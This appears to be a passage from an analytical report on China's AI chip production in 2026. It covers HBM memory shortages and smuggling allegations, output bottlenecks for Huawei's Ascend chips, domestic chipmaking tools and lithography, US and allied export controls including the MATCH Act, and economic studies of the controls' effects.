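Two people told Reuters that Chinese chipmakers have increasingly bought HBM through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times the normal price (*China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, 2026). The most detailed allegation is SemiAnalysis's claim that two distributors of Samsung products, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, supplied China with non-functional chips that had HBM attached, so the buyer was really paying for the memory. SemiAnalysis believes this trade stopped after it exposed the scheme, because the companies' revenues returned to normal, but it doesn't rule out other sources of HBM.

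Epoch estimated the volume of smuggled HBM from the same companies' revenues. It counted sales above their usual level as smuggled HBM and converted the money into memory at $15 a gigabyte. For 2026, this gives enough memory for 80,000 Ascend 950DTs. Epoch calls the estimate highly speculative. It may be too high, because if smuggled memory sells for several times the normal price, the same revenue represents far fewer gigabytes. Revenue can also rise above its usual level for reasons other than smuggling.

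In trade talks in 2025, China's government also asked Washington to relax the limits on HBM, but did not ask for more access to TSMC or for lithography machines, according to SemiAnalysis. This is good evidence that Beijing considered the HBM shortage the most urgent, although its negotiators may also have asked for what they thought they could get.

### Chinese HBM in late 2026

CXMT is the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, with 10% of global revenue in the second quarter of 2026, but it has almost none of the HBM market. By August, it had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the most widely sold type of HBM in 2026, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* (2026). Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon were testing it with their processors, and CXMT planned to expand production in 2027.

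A later Reuters report is less encouraging. At the end of October, CXMT expected to start limited production within two months, with a yield of only 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, and it was likely to cost more than foreign HBM3E. CXMT went ahead anyway because Chinese AI chipmakers were so short of memory, and several of them, including Huawei and Cambricon, had raised their chip prices by 20% to 50%.

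Stacking magnifies small differences in the quality of each layer. If each of eight layers has a 96% chance of being good, 72% of stacks work, compared with only 25% if the chance is 84%. These stack yields are close to those reported for SK Hynix and CXMT, respectively, so CXMT may need only a moderate improvement in each layer to triple its output of good stacks.

CXMT also has a commercial reason to hold back on HBM. At SK Hynix's densities, an HBM wafer holds about 54% as much data as an ordinary DRAM wafer. With a yield of 20% to 30%, CXMT would get only 11% to 16% as much usable memory as from a fault-free ordinary wafer, at a time when ordinary memory is scarce and expensive. In July 2026 the Taiwanese site TechNews, citing the South Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo, reported that the documents for CXMT's stock-market listing in Shanghai included no investment in HBM equipment. CXMT could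 still buy the equipment with other funds. SemiAnalysis has forecast that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025.

Downing (2026) reported in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* that no Chinese memory maker was producing HBM in volume by late November 2026, yet Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it. Huawei calls the memory in the 950DT HiZQ 2.0. Plausible suppliers include CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese company whose output Epoch assumes to be a tenth of CXMT's. Huawei could also have bought foreign memory and put its own name on it. A teardown might show who made the memory, as one did for the 910C.

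Huawei and CXMT are both due to present memory research at a leading chip-design conference in San Francisco in February 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research*. CXMT's immediate problem is making enough working memory stacks, though the presentations may provide some evidence about both companies' designs.

### Working out the bottleneck

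An AI chip needs dies, memory and packaging, and a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another:

finished chips = the smallest of (good dies ÷ dies per chip), (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip) and (packaging capacity).

The table applies this to the 910C in 2026, with Chinese memory only. The number of stacks is SemiAnalysis' September 2025 forecast for CXMT. The number of wafers is an assumption, about half of Nikkei's figure for all of China. There is no good public estimate of Huawei's packaging capacity, so the table assumes Huawei can package about as many chips as it shipped in 2025.

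| Part | Supply in 2026 | Enough for |
|---|---|---|
| Dies, two per chip | 10,000 wafers a month with 15 good dies each, or 1.8 million dies | 900,000 chips |
| HBM, eight stacks per chip | 2 million stacks | 250,000 chips |
| Packaging | as in 2025 | 800,000 chips |

Huawei could make 250,000 chips, or 200,000 if a fifth fail in packaging. Memory is the limit, so doubling SMIC's yield would not increase output. An extra million stacks of memory would add 125,000 chips before packaging losses. At 6.4 million stacks, packaging would become the limit instead. The 950DT eases the shortage somewhat, because its basic version needs four 24-gigabyte stacks instead of eight 16-gigabyte ones. If CXMT could make 2 million of the larger stacks, they would be enough for 500,000 chips.

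SemiAnalysis concluded from a similar calculation that Huawei's output would fall to about 300,000 chips in 2026. Epoch's later estimate of 1.5 million is much higher, mainly because Huawei found ways to do without Chinese HBM:

| Memory | Chip | Estimated output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 950PR | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled foreign HBM, made to last longer by smuggling in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 |
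| HBM from CXMT and XMC | 950DT | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 |

Half of the chips have no HBM. Of the 750,000 with HBM, about two thirds depend on foreign memory, most of it bought before the controls took effect. Epoch expects Huawei to use up the rest of its stockpile in 2026, leaving none for 2027.

The figure of 240,000 for Chinese HBM now looks too high. It would take nearly a million good stacks. Epoch assumes five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing the chip, so HBM3E that CXMT starts making in November or December can't be in a finished chip before 2027. CXMT may have supplied some older HBM3, which would also work in the 950DT, but that seems inconsistent with the lack of volume production. Without any Chinese HBM, Epoch's total would fall to 1.26 million.

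High black-market prices are unlikely to deter Huawei, because it can't sell the 950DT without memory. At Epoch's $15 a gigabyte, the 96 gigabytes in a basic 950DT would cost $1,440. Even at five times that price, the memory would cost $7,200, and Epoch assumes that the chip sells for around $20,000.

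## Chipmaking machines and the drive to build them in China

SMIC and CXMT can't make many more AI dies or memory stacks without more machines. The best machines come from American, Dutch and Japanese companies, whose governments restrict sales to China. Chinese factories have bought foreign machines ahead of new restrictions, while Chinese toolmakers have tried to build replacements. The toolmakers have advanced quickly in etching and deposition but remain many years behind in lithography.

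### The machines in a 7nm-class plant

A plant makes each layer of a chip with lithography machines, etching machines, and deposition machines, which lay down films of material. A machine called a track coats the wafer with light-sensitive resist before the lithography exposure and develops the pattern afterwards. Inspection machines find defects and check whether the lines are in the right place. SMIC depends on deposition and etching even more than TSMC does, because multiple patterning uses both heavily. Better Chinese deposition and etching machines therefore help SMIC make 7nm-class chips as well as older ones.

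The shares below come from China's semiconductor industry association, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

| Machine | Foreign leader | Chinese challengers | Chinese-made share of purchases in China, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | SMEE, Aishengna | 18% |
| Tracks | Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Kingsemi | no figure |
| Etching | Lam Research (US) | AMEC, Naura | over 40% |
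| Deposition | Applied Materials (US) | Naura | over 40% |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA (US) | SiCarrier | 25% |
| All machines | | | 35% |

These shares cover plants of every generation, and a 7nm-class plant would have fewer Chinese machines. CSIS thinks the gains in etching and deposition probably come from plants that make older chips. Most of the 18% in lithography is also for older chips or packaging. ASML has an estimated 98.7% of the world market for immersion DUV machines, the kind SMIC uses for its finest layers.

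The trend is less certain than the association's figures suggest. The association puts the overall share at about 10% three years earlier, but CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* found only 9.6% for 2023, and the brokerage Bernstein estimated 15%. CSIS's later paper gives 25% for 2024. A rise from 9.6% to 25% in one year would be remarkable, so part of the jump probably comes from different ways of counting. Reports that China has beaten its 30% target for 2025 also need care, because the 2015 government roadmap set that target for machines used at 20nm to 14nm, which are harder to make than the average machine counted in the 35% figure.

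### Three sets of rules

American, Dutch and Japanese controls overlap, but the American ones cover more. The Netherlands and Japan mainly require licences for particular machines, while BIS also restricts ordinary parts and the work of American engineers. In July 2019, the US government persuaded the Dutch to cancel SMIC's licence for an EUV machine, according to Reuters reporting that CSIS cites. The Dutch government began requiring licences for ASML's more advanced immersion machines in 2023 and added older models in 2024. Japan also tightened its rules in those years.

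If a Chinese company makes 28nm chips in one plant and 7nm chips in another, Applied Materials needs a licence to send even an ordinary part to the 7nm plant or to have its American engineers repair machines there. A Japanese or Dutch competitor may be free to supply the same part and send its own engineers, if its government hasn't listed the part and the part contains nothing that American rules cover. Peter Wennink, a former chief executive of ASML, has said the company can service most of its machines in China, but not with American spare parts that fall under export controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*.

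Sales to 28nm plants leave another gap in the controls, because an immersion machine that prints the layers of a 28nm chip can also print those of a 7nm-class chip with multiple patterning. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 investigation by the House Select Committee on the CCP, criticizes the rules for keeping advanced DUV equipment from certain Chinese companies while allowing its sale to others. The committee also faulted BIS for granting licences to sell machines to SMIC after adding it to the Entity List in 2020.

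### Buying ahead of the rules

Chinese companies had plenty of warning. American officials said from 2022 that they would update the controls every year, and the talks with the Dutch and Japanese governments took months. SEMI, the industry's trade association, publishes annual totals for machine purchases in China, which include purchases by foreign-owned plants:

| Year | Purchases in China | New controls |
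|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $18.7 billion | US restrictions on SMIC, in December |
| 2021 | $29.6 billion | |
| 2022 | $28.3 billion | US controls on machines for advanced plants, in October |
| 2023 | $36.6 billion | Dutch and Japanese licence requirements |
| 2024 | $49.5 billion | Wider Dutch controls; 24 more machine types in the US |
| 2025 | below 2024 | |

Chinese companies' purchases of chipmaking machines rose by 75% between 2022 and 2024, after the US introduced export controls in October 2022. CSIS concludes that the companies most likely ordered early to beat restrictions they expected. Toolmakers' executives thought so too. In July 2024, the heads of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, said Chinese customers were still trying to "digest" what they had bought. Some of the machines had probably not been installed yet.

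Stockpiling can't explain the whole increase, because China was also building many ordinary chip factories at the time. If stockpiling were the only cause, purchases should have collapsed once China had stocked up, but SEMI expects it to remain the world's largest buyer through 2027. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October 2026 that continued construction of Chinese plants would support demand in 2027 and beyond (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*).

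The purchases of immersion machines matter most for AI chips. The House committee found that more than half of those ASML sold in 2024 went to China. ASML deploys about 130 in a typical year, so that would be at least 65 machines. For a rough idea of what they could do, suppose each exposes 200 wafers an hour for 60% of the time, and a 7nm-class wafer needs 30 immersion exposures. One machine could then handle

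200 × 24 × 30 × 0.6 ÷ 30 = 2,880 wafers a month.

At that rate, SMIC would need about 21 machines to process the 60,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis expected from its 7nm lines in 2026. China bought three times as many in 2024 alone. Many went to memory makers and 28nm plants, and licence conditions may restrict how the buyers use them. Still, the country probably has enough immersion machines for several years of growth in AI chip production, if it can keep them working.

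### What Chinese toolmakers can supply

Naura, in Beijing, is the largest Chinese toolmaker and makes machines for etching, deposition and heat treatment. It took in 27.1 billion yuan ($4 billion) in the first nine months of 2025, more than four times its revenue for all of 2020. Some of that revenue comes from equipment for batteries and solar cells. Naura has orders into 2027. Tom's Hardware ranks it fifth in the world, ahead of KLA, but this seems inconsistent with KLA's revenue of about $12 billion a year. According to CSIS, Naura reportedly supplies 60% of the furnaces for oxidation and diffusion on SMIC's 28nm lines. It has also started to develop lithography machines.

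AMEC, in Shanghai, specialises in etching. Its revenue and profit each grew by more than 30% in 2025. SiCarrier, a newer Shenzhen company with reported links to Huawei, makes a wider range of machines. The United States put it on the Entity List in December 2024. In March 2025 it showed about 30 machines for etching, deposition, measurement and testing at a trade fair, but none for lithography. By September it reportedly had more than 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) of orders. The orders are better evidence of its progress than the exhibits, because a machine shown at a trade fair may be far from ready for a production line.

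SMEE, also in Shanghai, began trying to make lithography machines long before the American controls. Its most advanced product is a 90nm-class machine that works without water between lens and wafer. The machine's record is unclear. One Tom's Hardware article says it was in mass production in 2025, but another says it never reached sustained commercial sales. SMEE announced a 28nm-class immersion machine in 2023 but never deployed it. In December 2025 it won a government contract for a machine with 110nm resolution.

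In March 2026, a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of Naura, the memory maker YMTC and the design-software company Empyrean described China's toolmaking industry as "small, fragmented, and weak" and called on the government to consolidate it.

### The first Chinese immersion machines

The state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group may be the first result of such consolidation. It started in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) of capital and took on engineers from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei. SMIC has been testing a Yuliangsheng immersion machine since September 2025. The Financial Times compared that machine with a model ASML launched in 2008.

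In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai was making immersion machines, and Reuters identified it as Aishengna the next day. The reported plan is to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, which is few for "mass production". DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) says that Aishengna has delivered the first five and that chip plants are testing them. Neither the company nor its shareholders has confirmed these reports.

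The machines' accuracy and reliability matter more than their small number. At half the speed assumed above, 20 machines could expose about 29,000 7nm-class wafers a month, more than Nikkei's figure for China's whole output at 7nm and 5nm in early 2026. That assumes they are accurate and reliable enough, and no one has published figures for either. ASML's best immersion machine aligns one layer with another to within 2.5 nanometres while processing 330 wafers an hour. Multiple patterning leaves little room for error, so a less accurate machine might work for a 28nm chip but be useless for an AI chip.

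Aishengna also depends on imports. Late deliveries of Japanese parts have limited its output for 2026, and Chinese suppliers are weak in the lasers and lenses that a lithography machine needs. Even a Chinese machine that worked perfectly would need a track and resist. Tokyo Electron had 89% of the track market in 2022, while China's Kingsemi has reached only the 28nm class. Chinese companies supply less than 1% of immersion resist. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a commercially viable Chinese immersion machine capable of 7nm between 2032 and 2038, with a median of 2035.

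### EUV light and EUV chips

China has a prototype machine that produces EUV light, but as of August 2026 it had not made a chip or even exposed a wafer. A high-security laboratory in Shenzhen completed the prototype in early 2025, according to a Reuters investigation summarised by Tom's Hardware. CSIS reports that former ASML engineers built it with parts from older ASML machines obtained on the second-hand market. More than 3,000 researchers reportedly work on the wider programme, which Huawei coordinates.

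In an ASML machine, a laser hits droplets of molten tin and turns them into a plasma that gives off EUV light. Mirrors direct the light to the wafer because lenses would absorb it. The light has to be strong because a weaker source makes each exposure take longer. One Chinese team, led by a former ASML employee, converts 3.42% of its laser's energy into EUV light, compared with the roughly 5.5% needed for commercial use. Another team, in Harbin, has reached about 100 watts, while ASML's production machines deliver about 600. All else equal, a machine with a 100-watt source would process about a sixth as many wafers an hour as ASML's.

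Besides a stronger light source, the project needs extremely smooth mirrors and a stage that can position wafers to within a few nanometres. The machine also has to run for weeks with few breakdowns. ASML took almost two decades to get from its first prototype to mass production of chips in 2019. The Chinese engineers have the advantage of knowing which design works, and some of them have worked on it before. The government wants the machine to make its first working chips by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic. Volume production would come after that.

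### Public money and guaranteed customers

China's national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, has raised money in three phases: 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, about 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in May 2024. The total is roughly 687 billion yuan, or $95 billion. The managers of the third phase are reportedly redirecting its money towards lithography and chip-design software. CSIS estimates total public funding since 2014 at about $150 billion, so a good part of it came from outside the fund, for example from local governments. The fund bought a stake in AMEC in 2015, and Naura received $1.3 billion of state support in 2021.

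Money alone didn't get Chinese machines into factories, because chipmakers generally preferred foreign ones that they knew would work. Since the end of 2025, China's government has therefore reportedly required companies adding capacity to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers. This guarantees toolmakers sales and lets them find and fix faults on a working production line, an opportunity money can't easily buy. The chipmaker pays part of the cost if yields fall. Reaching half would be very hard for a 7nm-class plant with the Chinese machines now available, so the government probably has to make exceptions for advanced plants if it wants more AI chips.

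### Sales lost and kept

The controls did not shrink foreign toolmakers' business in China at first. CSIS found that Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA increased their Chinese revenue faster than their revenue elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figures are estimates). ASML, Tokyo Electron and Advantest, a Japanese maker of testing machines, also did better in China than in the rest of the world.

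Their position has since weakened, though less than their complaints might suggest. The three American companies still earned $19 billion in China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Direct shipments from the United States fell by 34% that year, which suggests the companies supplied more from factories in other countries. Applied Materials expects the controls to cost it $600 million to $710 million in its 2026 financial year, less than 4% of what the three companies earned in China in 2025.

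China's share of ASML's machine sales fell from 41% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, and ASML expects about 20% of its total sales in 2026 to come from China. But ASML's sales elsewhere are growing fast. In July it forecast total sales of €43 billion to €45 billion for 2026, and 20% of that is about €9 billion, roughly the same as its machine sales to China in 2024. The 2026 figure includes servicing, so machine sales to China have fallen somewhat, but by much less than China's share.

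Chinese competitors may eventually cost foreign toolmakers more than the controls do. If China's spending on chipmaking machines in 2025 was close to the $49.5 billion of 2024, a rise in the Chinese-made share from 25% to 35% would have moved about $5 billion a year from foreign to Chinese suppliers. TrendForce's *Geopolitics & Lithography* (2026) forecasts little threat to ASML but lower revenue for Western and Japanese makers of other machines for older chips.

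### The MATCH Act

Congress is considering a bill to make the allied rules as strict as the American ones. The original April version of the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would give allied governments 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. The administration could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days. If a country still had not complied, the Commerce Department would have to apply American rules directly to its machines, even if they contained only a trace of American technology.

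The bill would bar sales of immersion DUV machines to anywhere in China, except to existing plants that foreign companies own and run. It would also bar almost any equipment covered by American rules from going to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT, YMTC or any Chinese toolmaker. The restriction on toolmakers could especially hurt Aishengna, because it might cut off its supply of Japanese parts for its machines.

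The Senate text would also extend the countrywide ban to any other machine that China can't yet make well enough and in large enough numbers to meet 75% of its own demand. Read literally, this might cover every type in the table above. In April the sponsors narrowed the bill by dropping a countrywide ban on cryogenic etching machines, which cut very deep holes at low temperature, and relaxing the limits on servicing. ASML and others would now need American permission to service restricted machines in China. Under the original text, officials would have had to refuse it.

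The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act on 22 April 2026. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that members of Congress moved in July to add the act to the annual defence bill, along with two measures on AI chips. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the act needed from congressional leaders on 3 December. The combined defence bill was due within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the MATCH Act now has a good chance of becoming law.

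Supporters want to close what FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) calls the allied gap. If a Dutch or Japanese company can supply a similar machine when BIS refuses a licence, the American toolmaker loses a sale without any effect on China's AI chip industry. Writing the controls into law would also make it harder for an administration to trade them away, as one did with some of the limits on Nvidia's chips.

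The argument for limiting service and parts is stronger than the argument for stopping new sales, because China already has a large stock of immersion machines. The ones from ASML produce all of its advanced chips, and they need regular adjustment and replacement parts to stay accurate. Chinese plants have prepared for a cut-off by hiring independent engineers and buying parts on the grey market. Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*, citing the Financial Times, says some plants have improved their machines this way. A servicing ban would therefore probably reduce yields and raise costs gradually, but it's unclear by how much.

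The Dutch government objects to the method. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. Afterwards, the EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that European controls had "no leakage", according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). His remarks don't really address the House committee's complaint, which is mostly about sales that the Dutch rules allow.

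ASML could lose up to $9 billion of sales if the MATCH Act passes, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the bill would speed up China's development of competing machines. His forecast deserves some scepticism because ASML has a financial interest in stopping the bill. But Chinese chipmakers would certainly have less choice about buying from Aishengna.

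China could also retaliate against Europe. When Beijing restricted rare earth exports in 2025 in response to American trade measures, European companies suffered too. In *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, Reiners (2026) expects Beijing to make an example of the Netherlands if ASML stops servicing Chinese machines. Reiners adds that the White House could decide how strictly to apply the law, so ASML might lose little under President Trump and much more under a successor.

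Another problem is that the MATCH Act would give Chinese buyers at least five months, and possibly eight, to order machines and spare parts. They had only a month to stockpile HBM before the memory controls took effect. Toolmakers can't build lithography machines as quickly as Samsung could ship memory it already had, but spare parts are much easier to stockpile.

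## Did the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

ASML's finance chief is one of many people who argue that export controls strengthen China's chip industry. The industry has grown since 2022, but it was already growing before then, so the claim has to be that the controls made it grow faster. Nobody can observe how fast it would have grown without them.

The answer depends partly on which controls one imagines removing. Without the controls on chips, Chinese companies could have kept buying H100s and their successors, and Huawei would have had fewer customers. But SMIC could have bought EUV lithography machines and made better chips if there had been no controls on chipmaking equipment. The answer also depends on what one measures. The controls could have increased spending on Chinese chips, or those chips' market share, while reducing the number of advanced chips that Chinese plants make.

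### Why buyers turned to Chinese suppliers

For decades China's government pressed companies to buy Chinese chips, but most bought better foreign ones. In CSIS's study of localisation, Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell argue that the controls succeeded where this pressure had failed, because companies that might lose their foreign suppliers had their own reason to line up Chinese ones. The resulting orders help Chinese chipmakers improve their manufacturing as well as their sales, since chipmakers find and fix their faults mainly by filling customers' orders.

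The change began well before October 2022. In April 2018 the United States stopped sales of American-designed chips to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker. The next month Tencent's chairman, Pony Ma, said that China's advanced mobile payments were not enough if it lacked its own phones, chips and operating systems. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC and its suppliers put more than 800 people to work full time on removing American technology from its production. No significant American controls applied to YMTC at the time, so it seems to have been acting on fear of future ones.

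Huawei had less choice because it lost its American suppliers in 2019. A few years later, its Pura 70 phones contained 33 components from China and 5 from elsewhere, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*. Other companies have followed with AI chips. Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of its Zhenwu 810E chips, which it compares to Nvidia's H20. At least nine Chinese designers have each shipped or received orders for more than 10,000 chips.

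The government ordered some of this switching. In 2024, for instance, China's industry ministry reportedly told telecoms operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. The controls may have prompted such orders, but Beijing had long wanted to replace foreign chips.

Market share is also a poor guide to Chinese manufacturing. Huawei sold half of the Chinese AI cards shipped in 2025, and it had bought about enough dies from TSMC for all its 2024 and 2025 AI chips. Chinese designers' rising share therefore shows that buyers turned to them, but much of the manufacturing was still in Taiwan.

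### What China would have done anyway

China's government was seeking self-sufficiency in semiconductors before the US controls, and called for it in a 2006 national plan. In September 2015, more than two years before the ZTE ban, it published a roadmap with targets for chipmaking machines, including Chinese immersion lithography before 2025 and Chinese EUV before 2030. Shanghai Aishengna reportedly delivered its first immersion machines in 2026, and people close to the EUV project expect working chips around 2030, so both projects are running slightly behind that schedule. The controls could still have sped them up, because such targets are often optimistic and China might have missed them by more otherwise.

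Gregory Allen, who wrote CSIS's study of toolmakers, argues that there is no simple relationship between controls and technological progress. He mainly compares chipmaking with solar cells and electric cars. The United States put no export controls on the machines that make solar cells, yet China now dominates the production of both the cells and the machines. Naura makes machines for both solar cells and chips, and China's solar toolmakers have advanced much further than its chip toolmakers. Allen attributes the difference to the greater complexity of chipmaking machines. He also cites a 2024 Bernstein review, which found China likely to beat its 2015 targets for designing and manufacturing chips but at risk of missing those for machines and materials. Allen thinks the difficulty of each technology predicts these results better than the strictness of the controls does.

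The comparison with solar cells shows that China can advance quickly without controls, which is a good argument against the view that selling freely would keep it dependent. But solar cells and chips differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show that controls had no effect on chips. Allen accepts that the controls made Chinese companies and officials want local suppliers more, but he argues that wanting them is not enough.

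Research spending gives some support to this. Allen found that the combined research budgets of the eight largest publicly traded Chinese toolmakers grew extremely fast from 2015, but somewhat more slowly after 2021. If the October 2022 controls had set off a boom, growth should have picked up. The companies may already have been expanding about as fast as they could, or chipmakers may have spent so much on stockpiling foreign machines that they bought fewer Chinese ones for a while. However, the figures leave out SMEE and Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, and Huawei is the company most likely to have responded strongly to the controls.

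The order of the US measures probably mattered too. The measures of 2018 to 2020 alarmed Chinese companies, but Chinese toolmakers could still buy American parts and hire American experts. The United States did not cut off most of that help until October 2022. If the controls sped up Chinese toolmakers, they probably did so mostly in the more than four years before then, when the toolmakers had both foreign help and customers who were keener to buy from them.

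Controls on machines held SMIC back. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) argues that without them, SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 and then bought many more as the government paid for a large expansion. SMIC might have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, behind TSMC, and discouraged Western companies from investing.

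SMIC might have struggled even with EUV machines, since Samsung and Intel both have them and are still far behind TSMC. But even if EUV had only cut SMIC's defects from 0.25 to 0.1 per square centimetre, by reducing the number of manufacturing steps, each wafer would have yielded nearly three times as many working dies for Huawei's Ascend 910C.

### More demand, less supply

The controls on chips and the controls on machines push Chinese output in opposite directions, and a small model helps to keep them apart. Let *T* be the number of AI chips that buyers in China want, *F* the number of foreign chips they can get, and *K* the number that Chinese plants can make. If buyers take foreign chips first, then

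Chinese chips sold = the smaller of (T − F) and K.

Chip controls reduce *F*, which leaves more demand for Chinese chips. Machine controls reduce *K*. Suppose that buyers want 300 chips. The other numbers here are invented too:

| Controls | Foreign chips (F) | Demand left over (T − F) | Capacity (K) | Chinese chips sold | Demand not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 50 | 150 | 50 | 0 |
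| On chips only | 100 | 200 | 150 | 150 | 50 |
| On machines only | 250 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| On both | 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In this example, China makes twice as many chips under both controls as under none, but a third fewer than if the United States had restricted only chips. Someone who looked only at the first and last rows would miss that reduction and conclude that the controls had backfired.

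People disagree about the first row's assumption that buyers who could get Nvidia's chips would want only 50 Chinese ones. If SMIC had used EUV to make much better chips, buyers might have freely chosen 150 of them, in which case the two controls together would have cut Chinese output from 150 to 100. Nvidia's software would have kept many companies buying its chips even if Huawei's had been as fast, so a number nearer 50 is more plausible in the early years. Over a decade, with large state subsidies and a government that wanted companies to buy Chinese, 150 doesn't seem far-fetched.

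Once Chinese plants are running at full capacity, further chip controls don't increase their output. If the United States blocked another 50 foreign chips in the last row, demand for Chinese chips would rise to 250, but output would stay at 100 and prices would go up. The situation in 2026 was similar: SMIC and Huawei could not meet demand, and prices rose.

Higher prices do pay for expansion, but the controls on machines determine how much expansion the money buys:

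added capacity = money invested ÷ cost of each unit of capacity.

If chip controls double investment and machine controls triple the cost of each unit of capacity, the industry adds a third less capacity than before. SMIC can't buy an EUV machine from ASML at any price, so the cost of some kinds of capacity is effectively infinite. State funding also makes prices less important in China than elsewhere. The government would probably have paid for much of SMIC's expansion even if Nvidia had kept selling chips to China.

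Smuggled chips count as foreign chips in the model, so they weaken the effect of the chip controls. In the last row, suppose smugglers bring in 60 chips. Demand for Chinese chips falls from 200 to 140, which is still more than the plants can make, so Huawei sells as many as before. But it sells them at lower prices and has less to invest. Smuggling would reduce Chinese output directly only if it exceeded the shortage of 100 chips.

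Enough restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China to ease the shortage there. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports SemiAnalysis's estimate that these chips need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, that is roughly a million H100-class chips. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad also ease the shortage.

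The November 2026 rule on remote access therefore offers a test. It should increase demand for Huawei's chips when Huawei can't make many more. So far the main result has been a worse shortage. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, says Chinese analysts expect less access to advanced computing power for now and perhaps a faster move to Chinese chips.

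### What economists have measured

Several groups of economists have tried to measure how Chinese companies respond to American controls. Most use a method called difference-in-differences. They compare the change in companies that a control affected with the change in similar companies that it didn't, and attribute the gap to the control.

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has an unusually good comparison group. In 2006 BIS proposed restricting exports to China of 77 types of product with military uses, but it dropped 18 of them before the rule took effect in 2007. Importers of the dropped products were therefore in much the same position as importers of the restricted ones, except that they could keep buying.

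Other studies look at the Entity List. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), counts patents, as does *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* by Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025). *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* by Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) examines company accounts. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares whole fields of technology. *Throwing sand in the chips*, by Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) for the European Commission, uses monthly trade figures.

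| Study | Affected group | Comparison group | Change attributed to the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: importers | Firms that had imported products restricted in 2007; data to 2013 | Importers of the dropped products | R&D spending +49.1%; patent applications +41.3% |
| Liu and colleagues: suppliers | 1,321 Chinese suppliers of restricted products | 677 suppliers of dropped products | Related patent applications +361% |
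| Cao and colleagues | Firms put on the Entity List from 2013 to 2019 | Firms in the same sector with similar patent histories | Patent applications −9.9%, or −14.0% adjusted for quality |
| Zhang and colleagues | Entity List firms with shares traded in China, 2017 to 2022 | Traded firms not on the list | Patent applications and R&D up |
| Albertson and colleagues | 149 firms on the Entity List, 2012 to 2024 | Similar firms in the same industries | Revenue −58%; employees −33% |
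| *Sino-US S and T Frictions* | Technology fields under American restrictions | Other fields | American patent applications in China −12% to −40% |
| Bonnet and colleagues | Restricted chips and chipmaking machines sold to China, 2017 to 2024 | Other products and destinations | American chip exports −21%; other countries' machine exports +66.2% |

The 361% increase amounts to about 0.07 more patent applications per supplier per year, because the suppliers started from almost nothing. They went from roughly one related application a year for every fifty firms to one for every eleven. The importers' results are more substantial, but they are less certain than they look, because the rise in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant when Liu and colleagues matched the firms more closely.

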